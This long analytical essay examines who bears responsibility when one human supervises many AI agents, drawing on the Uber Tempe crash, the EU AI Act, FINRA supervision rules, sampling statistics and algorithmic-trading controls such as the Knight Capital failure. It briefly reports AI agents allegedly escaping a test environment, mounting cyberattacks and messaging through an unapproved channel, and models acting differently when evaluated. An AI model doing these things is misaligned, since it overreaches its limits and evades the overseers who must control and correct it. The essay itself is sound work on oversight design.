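On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down shortly before the impact, and police said she had been streaming a television show. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

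Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board reported in its preliminary findings that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which Elish reports would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber's system disabled that feature whenever the car drove itself.

In its 2019 final report, the board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety assessments and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

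MIT Technology Review, which compared this crash with Flight 447, distinguishes between who deserves the blame and who gets it. The driver in Tempe deserved some of the blame, because watching the road was her job. But Uber designed that job, and people are bad at responding to an emergency after long periods in which they haven't had to intervene. Elish notes that Google dropped the idea of a car that hands over to a person in difficult situations because it could not reasonably solve that problem. Uber kept the driver in this role and switched off the brakes that might have made up for her inattention, but only she was convicted of a crime.

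### What changes with 40 agents

The Tempe driver had one car to watch and could brake it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an overseer needs: enough causal power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The driver's lapse was mostly one of self-control. A supervisor of a large fleet first loses causal power and access to the facts, however conscientious she is. Blame normally requires both, since we don't usually blame people for what they could not have known or changed.

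Suppose the lender's agents get one file in 200 wrong. A supervisor with a single agent signs 96 files in an eight-hour day and has time to read them all, including the wrong one that comes up about every two days. With 40 agents she signs 3,840 files a day, of which about 19 are wrong, so her name is on 40 times as many errors. She still has time to read only about 133 files properly, and unless something directs her to the bad ones, she will on average read fewer than one of the 19.

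The supervisor also has less control over a fleet than over a single agent. Stopping one agent delays 12 files an hour and hardly anyone notices, but stopping the fleet delays 480, and she'll have to justify it to a manager. Only the provider can repair a fault that the agents share. The head of credit sets the lending rules, and someone above the supervisor decided that one person was enough, but the approval log lists none of these people.

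Hindsight makes the supervisor's position worse. An investigator who opens a wrong refusal a year later already knows it is wrong and can spend an hour on it, so the misread payslip will be obvious. Because copies of one agent tend to repeat the same mistake, the investigator may find that error in hundreds of files the supervisor approved. This would look like gross carelessness, though she may have missed only one repeated fault.

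*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a reviewer who handled 300 proposals a day, less than a tenth of her load, and approved harmful ones. It treats those approvals as evidence that the oversight design had failed, and argues that they did not shift the organisation's accountability to her. No court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviewed its work, so this argument is not settled law.

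The lender can fairly reply that the supervisor knew she was approving files she had not read. Nobody forced her to present a glance as a review. I would hold her responsible for that, but it is a smaller wrong than causing 19 bad decisions a day. Most of the blame for it passes to her manager if she told him in writing that she couldn't read the files and he told her to carry on, but she keeps more of it if she stayed quiet because the job was easy.

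### Fink's reading of Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act could create the same position by law. Melanie Fink, a Leiden scholar of European law who wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the Act, studies oversight in public authorities such as border and tax agencies. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she warns that officials can be answerable on paper for decisions shaped by an AI system, even though they had neither the time nor the knowledge to affect the outcome. She calls this setting the human up for failure. Such a person becomes what Elish calls a "liability sponge", bearing responsibility that nobody else has clearly taken. Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly criticises the Act for giving overseers a list of tasks that presumes "almost superhuman capacities".

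Fink also warns that an organisation with a human in the loop may cut back its other safeguards. Suppose tests show that the lender's agents misread some overseas payslips. The provider could spend months fixing the fault, or the lender could add a line to the supervisor's instructions telling her to watch for it. Adding the line takes little effort and makes her responsible for the risk on paper, but applicants are no safer if she has six seconds per file. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which is a reason not to substitute oversight for those requirements. But the provider is the first to judge whether it has done enough about a risk.

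Fink would still keep people involved. She thinks they are poor at checking an algorithm's output for accuracy but can give affected people a hearing. At the lender, this would mean moving the supervisor from the approval queue to the contested refusals. She would then have the facts and the power to change the result, so it would be fairer to hold her answerable for it.

### Who bears the consequences under EU law

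"Blame" can mean several things, and they need not fall on the same person.

| Consequence | What it depends on | Who is likely to bear it at the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral blame | What each person knew and could have changed | Mostly those who set the workload and built the agents |
| Discipline at work | The employment contract and national labour law | The supervisor, because her employer decides |
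| Criminal liability | An offence under national law, usually involving intent or negligence | A person or, where national law allows it, the company |
| Civil liability | A legal ground for compensation | Usually the lender, sometimes the provider |

The AI Act puts its duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the supervisor. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds a gap in this division, because over-reliance on the system arises among the deployer's staff but the provider has the duty to enable awareness of it. After a failure, the deployer could blame the interface and the provider could blame the staffing.

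The most likely consequence for the supervisor herself is discipline. The lender can dismiss or demote her without proving in court that she caused anyone's loss, although she may be able to challenge the decision afterwards. The lender also judges her conduct in a situation it created. An internal rule that she must "review every file" is useless as a safeguard at 480 files an hour, but the lender can later cite her for breaking it.

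A refused loan is unlikely to lead to criminal charges. Such charges matter more where agents can injure people. In the Flight 447 ruling, a court convicted companies rather than looking only at individuals.

A refused applicant who wants compensation will usually sue the lender, which has the money. Most EU countries make employers liable for harm that their staff negligently cause at work, though the rules differ. The case can still focus on the supervisor, because her approval on the file may be the easiest evidence of negligence to find. She would argue that a careful person in her place would have missed the error too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. If automation bias causes this large a share of trained professionals' errors, a single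 missed error is weak evidence of carelessness. The applicant could also argue that the lender itself was negligent in giving one person 40 agents, or claim compensation under the GDPR if the lender breached it.

The EU planned to make such cases easier to prove through the AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted court procedure to the problems of evidence that AI creates. The European Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer reports no successor. The new Product Liability Directive remains, and EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It provides for disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some circumstances, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The defendant can rebut the presumption.

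The directive applies to manufacturers, including software makers, so the provider can be liable even if no one shows that a supervisor was careless. But it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial loss. A patient injured by a faulty agent could use it, but an applicant who lost a house because of a wrongful refusal probably could not.

Under strict liability, whoever deploys an agent would pay for the harm it does, however careful the supervisor was. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats this as an open legal question, including for a person responsible for a whole swarm. It warns that firms would struggle to manage or insure the exposure without better ways to control agents and trace what they did. It also argues that published incidents have already made unauthorised actions by agents a foreseeable kind of harm, so a deployer can't escape liability for negligence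 by saying a particular action was unpredictable.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, it is the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks carried out by OpenAI's agents. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped their test environment in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

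California's claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, which includes the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. Neither claim requires the state to single out an employee who should have noticed. The defendants are two OpenAI entities and 100 placeholders for parties the state has yet to identify.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told NPR that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). NPR also reports that the company had admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

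The case resembles the Therac-25 more than Tempe. Nobody was approving the agents' actions one by one, so there was no obvious operator to blame, and attention went to the company. That fits Elish's theory, although one case can't confirm it. It also suggests that firms have an incentive to put a powerless reviewer in front of their agents, because doing so may protect them from public blame better than admitting nobody was watching.

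### Whether responsibility should move upward

Firms should still name responsible people. Someone who will have to answer for a failure has a reason to ask questions, keep notes and refuse a 41st agent, whereas members of a department that shares the duty can easily leave it to each other. American aviation law is a good model because it makes the pilot in command both directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over its operation, so she can refuse to take off whatever the airline's schedule requires. Elish complains that this rule stayed the same while computers took over much of the flying. The equivalent authority for the lender's supervisor would be the power to cut the number of active agents without asking permission.

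If she cannot have that power, the responsibility should go to whoever does. The UK's Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, takes roughly this approach by holding people who control staffing and budgets responsible. Firms must tell the regulator what each senior manager is responsible for. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can take action personally against the manager responsible for that area if it can show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. At a British version of the lender, the regulator could ask the executive in charge of lending how she decided that one person could supervise 40 agents, and what she did when the review times fell to six seconds.

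This answers much of Elish's objection, though not all of it, because the executive, unlike the supervisor, can change the ratio. But the executive may know little about how the agents work, and she can't repair a fault in the provider's model. She could also become a crumple zone if the board set a cost target that made proper supervision impossible. Liability based on "reasonable steps" can also encourage paperwork. An executive might protect herself by demanding a sign-off on every file and a monthly statement from the supervisor that all reviews were thorough, which would push the blame back to the person with six seconds per file. To prevent that, a regulator would have to treat the supervisor's workload as part of the executive's duty and give little weight to any signature that the workload made meaningless.

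## Risk-based review: how broker-dealers supervise what they cannot read in full

For most of their staff's work, US securities firms do not require a sign-off on every file, so they have no proof that somebody looked at everything. Their regulator requires every licensed employee to have a named supervisor, but the supervisor may read only part of the employee's work if the firm has a sound way of choosing that part.

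A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities, such as shares and bonds, as a broker for its customers or as a dealer for itself. Nearly all broker-dealers that serve the public belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Employees who sell or trade securities have to register with FINRA, usually after passing an exam. Their supervisors, whom FINRA calls principals, have to register too.

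Even human brokers produce more than one supervisor can read. If 30 brokers in a branch each handle 60 emails a day, a principal who spent one minute on each email would need 30 hours a day, not counting the time to review trades.

### What Rule 3110 requires

The main rule is FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, which took effect on 1 December 2014 as part of a consolidated set of rules, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014). Each firm must run a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules, and must write down its procedures, keep them current and enforce them. Final responsibility stays with the firm. FINRA's *Supervision*, an overview of the rules, adds that the procedures should identify the individuals responsible for each review.

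The firm must assign a supervisor to every registered person and keep, for at least three years, a record of who held supervisory roles and when. With narrow exceptions, supervisors may not supervise their own work or depend on the people they supervise for their pay or their job. The firm must also guard against conflicts from the revenue a supervised person brings in. The lender's supervisor would have such a conflict if her bonus depended on how many files the agents closed.

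Rule 3110 doesn't limit how many brokers one supervisor may have. It comes closest by presuming that a principal will be the on-site supervisor of only one office that performs sensitive functions, such as executing orders or approving new accounts. A firm that wants to assign a principal two such offices must consider, among other things, whether she has "the capacity and time" for both, and must record why it considers the arrangement reasonable. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no such presumption. A similar rule would require the lender to explain in writing how one employee can supervise 40 agents, and a regulator could challenge the explanation before any applicant was harmed.

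A principal must review all of the firm's securities transactions and leave written evidence of having done so. Read alone, this would be impossible at a large firm, but the rule's supplementary material allows risk-based review. A firm need not examine each transaction in detail if its system gives it enough information to focus on the areas with the greatest numbers and risks of violation. Software might, for instance, sort the day's trades and send the principal those that are unusually large for the customer's account. Every trade still passes through the system, although a person reads only a few of them. (Separately, the SEC's market access rule requires automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange.)

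Similar rules apply to emails and other messages. The firm's review must identify certain kinds, including customer complaints and instructions, and the firm decides how much of the rest to read. If it lets some correspondence go out unread, it must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and check whether they comply. The record of each review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and anything the firm did about a significant problem. "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review" under the rule, so the lender's log of six-second approvals would be almost worthless as evidence of review.

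A principal may delegate parts of message review to unregistered people, but remains responsible for the result and must take reasonable steps to see that they do the work properly.

### Testing and certification

A firm could follow its procedures even if they were poor, so FINRA also requires firms to test them. *3120. Supervisory Control System* requires a firm to designate principals and identify them to FINRA. These principals must test whether the firm's procedures are reasonably designed and change them where the tests show a need. They must also report to senior management at least once a year. Firms with gross revenue of $200 million or more must include extra material in the report, such as a summary of customer complaints.

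Rule 3130 requires the chief executive to certify every year that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review, test and modify its compliance policies and supervisory procedures. The chief executive must also have met the chief compliance officer to discuss these processes. In October 2026, FINRA was preparing to change the annual deadline for this certification.

The chief executive certifies that the processes exist, not that everyone obeyed the rules, which she could not know. The certificate is a weak guarantee for any individual customer, but the person who signs it can hire more reviewers.

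### When a supervisor is liable

The Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC sanction a firm or an individual for failing reasonably to supervise a person who commits a violation. It provides a defence if the firm had procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable. The supervisor must also have carried out her own duties under those procedures and had no reasonable cause to believe that people were ignoring them.

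Whether a principal has a defence therefore depends largely on warning signs, which the industry calls red flags. A principal has a good defence if they never saw a fraudulent email because it fell outside a sensible sample, but they will struggle to claim it if they had received three complaints about the same broker and done nothing.

This would protect the lender's supervisor from some of the unfairness of being judged in hindsight. An investigator would have to ask whether she did her assigned work and followed up on warnings, and could not simply point to one misread payslip among thousands. But the protection depends on having procedures she can follow, such as reading 130 chosen files a day and investigating every cluster of complaints. If the procedures told her to review every file, she would be in breach on her first day.

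FINRA can also act against a firm for having a poor system, even if no broker has done anything wrong. In December 2021 it reported a case against the broker-dealer Ecoban Securities. According to Global Relay, a vendor of compliance software, Ecoban had no system for capturing business messages on personal devices. The firm had also failed to carry out its annual review, test its processes or report findings to senior managers, and FINRA fined it $40,000. As Global Relay describes it, the case concerned these failures rather than a customer's losses. A larger firm might have thought it cheaper to pay a fine of that size than to build the system.

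A firm with a supervisory system can still fail if the system cannot detect a particular kind of misconduct. In its 2019 examination findings, FINRA described firms that had not identified or stopped brokers who created and cancelled fictitious orders to get around sales limits. Whether a system is reasonably designed therefore depends on what it can detect as well as on how many items people read.

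### How much a sample can find

Suppose a share *p* of the lender's files is faulty and a reviewer checks *n* files at random. Each check finds nothing with probability 1 − *p*, so

chance of finding at least one faulty file = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this chance to 95% gives the number of checks needed, which is about 3 divided by *p* for rare faults. The last column below uses the 133 files that the lender's supervisor can read properly in an eight-hour day.

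| Share of files that are faulty | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Working days for one supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | About a quarter of a day |
| 1% | 299 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 23 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 225 |

Errors take longer to find when the agents are better. The figures are based on a practically unlimited supply of files. In a single day's 3,840 files, a rate of 0.1% means about four are faulty, and roughly 2,000 checks would be enough, though that is still more than half of the day's files.

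A sample that is likely to include at least one faulty file can still miss most of them. If 1% of the day's files are faulty, there are about 38 of them. A sample of 299 covers just under 8% of the files, so on average it catches about three, and the other 35 faulty decisions stand. If the reviewer checks 299 files and finds no faults, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the day's files are faulty, but there could still be dozens of wrong decisions every day.

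All this assumes that she recognises every fault she sees. A reviewer who notices only half of them needs 598 checks instead of 299. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a reviewer who caught faults at that rate would need about 2,200 checks. A lender can't interpret its sample without knowing what share of faults its reviewers catch, which it could measure by planting known errors.

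Choosing files by risk can greatly improve the odds of finding a fault. Suppose 120 of the day's files contain an overseas payslip, and all 38 faults are among them. Eight random checks within that group would give a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, while random checks across the whole fleet would need to cover roughly 300 files for the same chance. But this requires somebody to suspect overseas payslips first. A lender that read only the files it considered risky would miss faults in the rest, so it needs a random sample as well.

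In both cases the sample is much better at revealing a pattern than at protecting individuals. A supervisor who finds three files with the same misread payslip knows what to look for, but this helps the other 35 applicants only if somebody goes back and finds them.

### What FINRA has said about AI agents

Debevoise & Plimpton's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that AI agents were a new focus of FINRA's annual oversight report in December 2025. The FINRA report's chapter *GenAI* warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and that long chains of steps can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track and restrict what agents do, and where to put a human in the loop. For generative AI in general, it mentions logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used.

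In the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert then listed tasks for which member firms were trying out agents, including fraud detection, market surveillance and trade execution. Ruppert concedes that agents may lack "the transparency and predictability that traditional supervisory and governance practices assume". The post, which Mondaq's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI* also covers, creates no new requirements.

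The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's obligations change materially once an AI system can take action rather than only generate content. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, however, says in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". Randich is right about the text of the rules, but the same words can require much more of a firm when its AI can act. A supervisory system "reasonably designed" for a chatbot that drafts emails would hardly be reasonable for an agent that places trades. Randich also expects accountable people to matter more as systems become more autonomous.

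Currently, a principal must generally approve each retail communication, such as an advertisement or a mass email to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days, before the firm uses it. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026) proposes to let firms decide, based on risk, which categories need advance approval. Its reasons include the changing nature of social media and the speed and volume of AI-generated material. Firms would have to weigh factors such as the product's complexity, whether the message recommends an investment, and any history of problems. They would also have to train staff, monitor compliance and keep evidence. The consultation closed on 11 September, and according to the October agenda, FINRA plans to file the change with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027. Guidance on AI tools is also in preparation, following a roundtable in September.

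FINRA proposes to drop the general approval requirement rather than demand more approvers, because firms produce more output than people can approve. Data in the notice partly support this choice. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA received 1,315 filings of one kind of fund advertisement, which contained performance rankings or comparisons that the funds had published themselves. It found 176 of them, or about 13%, noncompliant, even though the rules required a principal to approve each one before filing. FINRA calls this rate relatively low and wants to let firms file such advertisements after first use. But the data don't show how many faulty advertisements the principals had stopped, and that number could change sharply if fewer items reach them.

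### Whether the model fits a fleet of agents

Some law firms see financial supervision as a template for AI. Katten proposes that a firm assign a senior person to answer for the conduct of each highly autonomous system, much as a principal answers for a broker. That person would need the authority to pause the system and enough knowledge to tell when to do so. The firm would set out in writing how it monitors the system and when it escalates activity to a person, in more detail for more autonomous systems. Katten's best argument is that a regulator could enforce this by examining the firm's arrangements, without understanding every technical detail of a model.

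In *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues take the comparison with employees further. They propose that firms distinguish what an agent can technically access from what it is authorized to do, and enforce the limits of that authority with permissions and approval gates as well as written instructions. Firms would also test powerful agents under adversarial conditions, and restrict, retrain or suspend those that exceeded their authority. These lawyers advise the firms that would be subject to such rules, and a reasonableness standard gives those firms considerable discretion. Even so, the proposals are more concrete than the AI Act's phrase "necessary support".

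Rule 3110 would need some rewriting to cover AI agents directly. It requires a firm to assign each registered person to a supervisor, but an agent isn't a registered person, so the rule doesn't require the firm to name a supervisor for each agent. The rule applies to agents indirectly, through the firm's duty to supervise its business and review its transactions.

A greater difficulty is that checking a sample of work deters misconduct by brokers but not by AI agents. A broker who knows that her principal reads one email in 20 has a reason to behave in all 20, because she could lose her licence and her career. National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons* attributes the misconduct that firms have long investigated, such as unauthorised trading and excessive trading to earn commission, to personal benefit, convenience or fear of consequences. Sanctions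 can work on all of these motives, but an agent has no licence to lose, so sampling its files can only detect problems. The lender therefore needs a larger sample, or better-chosen files, to get the same protection. Katten also notes that advanced models can sometimes recognise an evaluation and behave differently. The lender should therefore choose which files to check only after the agents have finished them, so that nothing in a file reveals whether anyone will read it.

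Rule 3110 also requires firms to consider a broker's disciplinary history, which is a useful guide to risk. An agent's record can suddenly become a less useful guide. Anderson (2026), in *AI, Cybersecurity And Digital Assets*, points out that a system a firm evaluated six months ago may operate differently once the underlying model changes, even if employees still see the same interface. After such a change, the lender should check all 40 agents more heavily for a while, as it would new recruits.

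Because the agents are copies, all 40 can start making the same mistake on the same morning, which 30 brokers rarely do. If an update makes the agents mishandle 30% of files, nine random checks have a 95% chance of finding the failure. A supervisor who checks files as they close needs about half an hour for nine checks, and in that time the agents finish some 260 files, nearly 80 of them faulty. If she draws her sample at the end of the day, more than 1,100 faulty decisions have already gone out. Brokerage rules that allow review after the event were written for mistakes that accumulate at human speed, so a lender that borrows them should check throughout the day and pause the agents when faults cluster.

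Agents can also be easier to monitor than human brokers. Ecoban's brokers could do business on their own phones, out of the firm's sight, but a lender can route everything its agents do through software that records each document they open and each message they send. The record has to come from that software, not from the agents' own summaries, and it is complete only if the agents have no other way to communicate. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged messages through a channel that nobody had approved.

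With such a log, the lender can correct many of the errors that sampling misses. Once the supervisor has found three misread payslips, the lender can search for every file with a payslip of that type, including those from previous weeks. The provider can correct the fault in all 40 agents at once, while retraining 40 brokers might take a firm months. The lender can then run the old files through the corrected agents and have a person review each refusal that changes, which can lead it from the three errors in the sample to the other 35. American rules already require a prompt internal investigation when a firm's review identifies a trade that may involve insider trading or manipulation. A rule for agents should require the same kind of search after any shared fault.

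A search for patterns would still miss errors without a common cause, such as an agent overlooking a letter that explains one applicant's missed payments. Compensation may make up for a customer's loss on a bad trade, but it won't get this applicant the house. European law also sets a limit that Rule 3110 does not. The lender could sample refusals only if an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR applied, because no person takes part in a refusal outside the sample.

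## Real-time monitoring: the duties on algorithmic trading

A principal can review a broker's emails the next day, but a trading algorithm's orders need faster review because a faulty algorithm can ruin a firm within the hour. In algorithmic trading, software automatically sets some feature of an order, such as its price, size or timing. By 2010 such software could place more than 1,000 orders a second, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The SEC gave the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that repeatedly orders 300 shares at $20 each. At that rate, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

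No supervisor could approve orders as fast as algorithms place them, and neither American nor EU law requires it. Firms have to set limits in advance and let software enforce them, while people monitor the trading and decide when to stop it.

### The American rule: limits before the order

The SEC was worried about brokers who let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. The broker was legally responsible for every such order, but some orders never passed through its systems, so it could be unaware of them and had no way to stop them. Some brokers simply relied on the customer's assurance that suitable controls existed.

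Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, ended this practice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, orders whose price or size falls outside set parameters, and orders that look like duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The controls must be "reasonably designed", which is also FINRA's standard for supervising brokers, but they must work before the order reaches the market.

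These controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may leave certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer and is better placed to make them, but the broker remains responsible. It may not delegate the financial limits. The firm responsible for the orders therefore also controls the limits on them. If the same principle applied to lending, the lender would set its agents' limits instead of relying on the software company's defaults, and the agents would be unable to change them.

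The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. FINRA's annual certificate is weaker because it covers only processes.

### The EU rules: limits, live monitoring and a kill function

In the EU, the main duty comes from Article 17 of MiFID II, a directive on investment firms. It requires firms that use trading algorithms to have suitable limits, prevent erroneous orders, and test and monitor their systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which has applied since January 2018, sets out the details and creates several layers of control.

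| Control | When it acts | Who or what acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caps on instruments, orders, positions and markets | The firm sets them before an algorithm goes live | A designated person authorises the launch |
| Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages | Before each order | Software blocks or cancels the order |
| Execution throttle | After a set number of repeated executions | Software disables the system until a designated person re-enables it |
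| Live monitoring | Whenever the firm is sending orders | The trader in charge and an independent risk function |
| Kill function | In an emergency | The firm immediately cancels any or all unexecuted orders |
| Surveillance for market manipulation | By the next trading day | Software raises alerts and staff investigate |

A firm can submit an order that its limits have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the exception and a designated individual has to authorise it.

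The trader in charge of an algorithm probably knows best how it should behave, but she may be reluctant to stop a profitable strategy. This is a good reason to require a second monitor, who must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge her. The lender has one person monitoring its agents and no second monitor.

The regulation requires alerts to appear within five seconds of the event but sets no deadline for the human response, which must only be timely. An algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second could send 5,000 before the alert appeared, and thousands more before anyone read it. Live monitoring is therefore a poor defence against a sudden malfunction. It is more useful for catching problems that the limits miss, such as a series of orders that each look normal but together push up a price.

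The kill function also depends on good records, because the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The function cannot cancel orders that have already been executed.

### Whether firms must weigh algorithms against staff

The regulation is more explicit about staffing than the AI Act. Firms must employ "a sufficient number of staff with the necessary skills" to manage their algorithms. Risk and compliance staff need the skill to follow up automatic alerts and the authority to challenge traders. One recital adds that a firm's arrangements should reduce its dependency on a single person or unit, which the lender's do not.

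However, the regulation doesn't limit the number of algorithms per trader. It comes closest in the yearly self-assessment, which the risk management function draws up, internal auditors check and senior management approves. The firm must then remedy any deficiencies. An annex lists what the firm must consider about its scale, including the number of algorithms and strategies running in parallel and the number of traders and other staff. The regulation doesn't require the firm to compare the two figures or set a maximum ratio, so a firm with 400 algorithms and four traders could record both numbers and take no further action on them.

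The list is a weak constraint. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that firms should take the criteria into account but don't need to comply with them. ESMA also expects firms to state whether they comply with each article of the regulation. A firm therefore has to claim in writing every year that it has enough staff, and a regulator who saw 400 algorithms and four traders could ask it to justify that claim. Article 26 of the AI Act doesn't require the lender to make such a statement.

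The self-assessment also includes a stress test, in which firms must show that their systems and controls, including live monitoring, can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The test is mainly about computing capacity, but the idea would also suit human supervisors. A lender could simulate a morning with twice the usual number of alarms and see how many its supervisor answers in time. This would be more informative than the ratio of agents to staff, because it measures the work that reaches her.

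### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares when one of its systems failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending a series of smaller ones to the market, and used a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

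In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent out its orders, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg, so on the missed server the signal switched the old function back on.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received customers' orders and, without a working counter, kept trying to fill them. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second.

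At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The firm's main monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

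Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians tried to find the problem while the system kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so more orders activated it and the problem got worse.

By the end, Knight had unintentionally built up a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have.

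The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the last point before orders left the firm, and that it had no firm-wide capital limits that could stop orders automatically. Knight's earlier reviews had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. The firm fixed that fault but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it said that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule rather than that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but still treated it as a violation.

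The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC brought the case against the firm, not the technician who missed a server, and only the firm could have prevented most of the failures the SEC described.

According to the SEC, a procedure for monitoring the 97 emails could have prevented the events of that day. But once trading had started, even attentive employees could not have enforced the $2 million limit. If Knight's positions had grown at an even rate, they would have passed the limit in about one second, so only an automatic stop could have worked in time.

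People could still have prevented most of the damage after that. Again assuming an even rate, switching the system off after five minutes would have avoided almost 90% of the trades. Knight's employees could have done this without knowing what Power Peg was, if they had had a rule telling them when to disconnect the system and the authority to do it. The same division of labour is sensible for agents. Automatic limits contain harm that is too fast for people, while people watch for patterns that no limit covers and decide when to halt.

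### What supervisors found in 2024

After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined how EU investment firms used pre-trade controls, the automatic limits applied before an order is sent. The 2024 review found that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust". ESMA responded with its non-binding briefing of February 2026.

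Firms must have hard blocks, which stop any order that breaches a limit. A trader can't override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first thoroughly reviews the limit, and risk and compliance staff must take part in any change to the limit. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if the trading desk can override it. It also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn a trader when an order is getting close to a limit but let her override the warning.

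ESMA also recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as entering the order again, and that repeated soft blocks alert the monitoring staff. This is good advice for designing approval requests for agents. Claude Code's users could accept permission requests with very little effort, so their approvals carried little information. A supervisor who has to retype the loan amount before overriding a warning will at least have looked at it. Retyping takes time, though, so a lender would have to reserve it for a small number of warnings.

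Traders could get around a size limit by splitting one large order into several small ones. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the original order and to the running total of its parts, as well as to each part. The lender similarly needs a limit for its whole fleet of agents, as well as for each agent. If each of 40 agents may pay out up to €10,000, the fleet can pay out €400,000 in a single round without any agent exceeding its limit.

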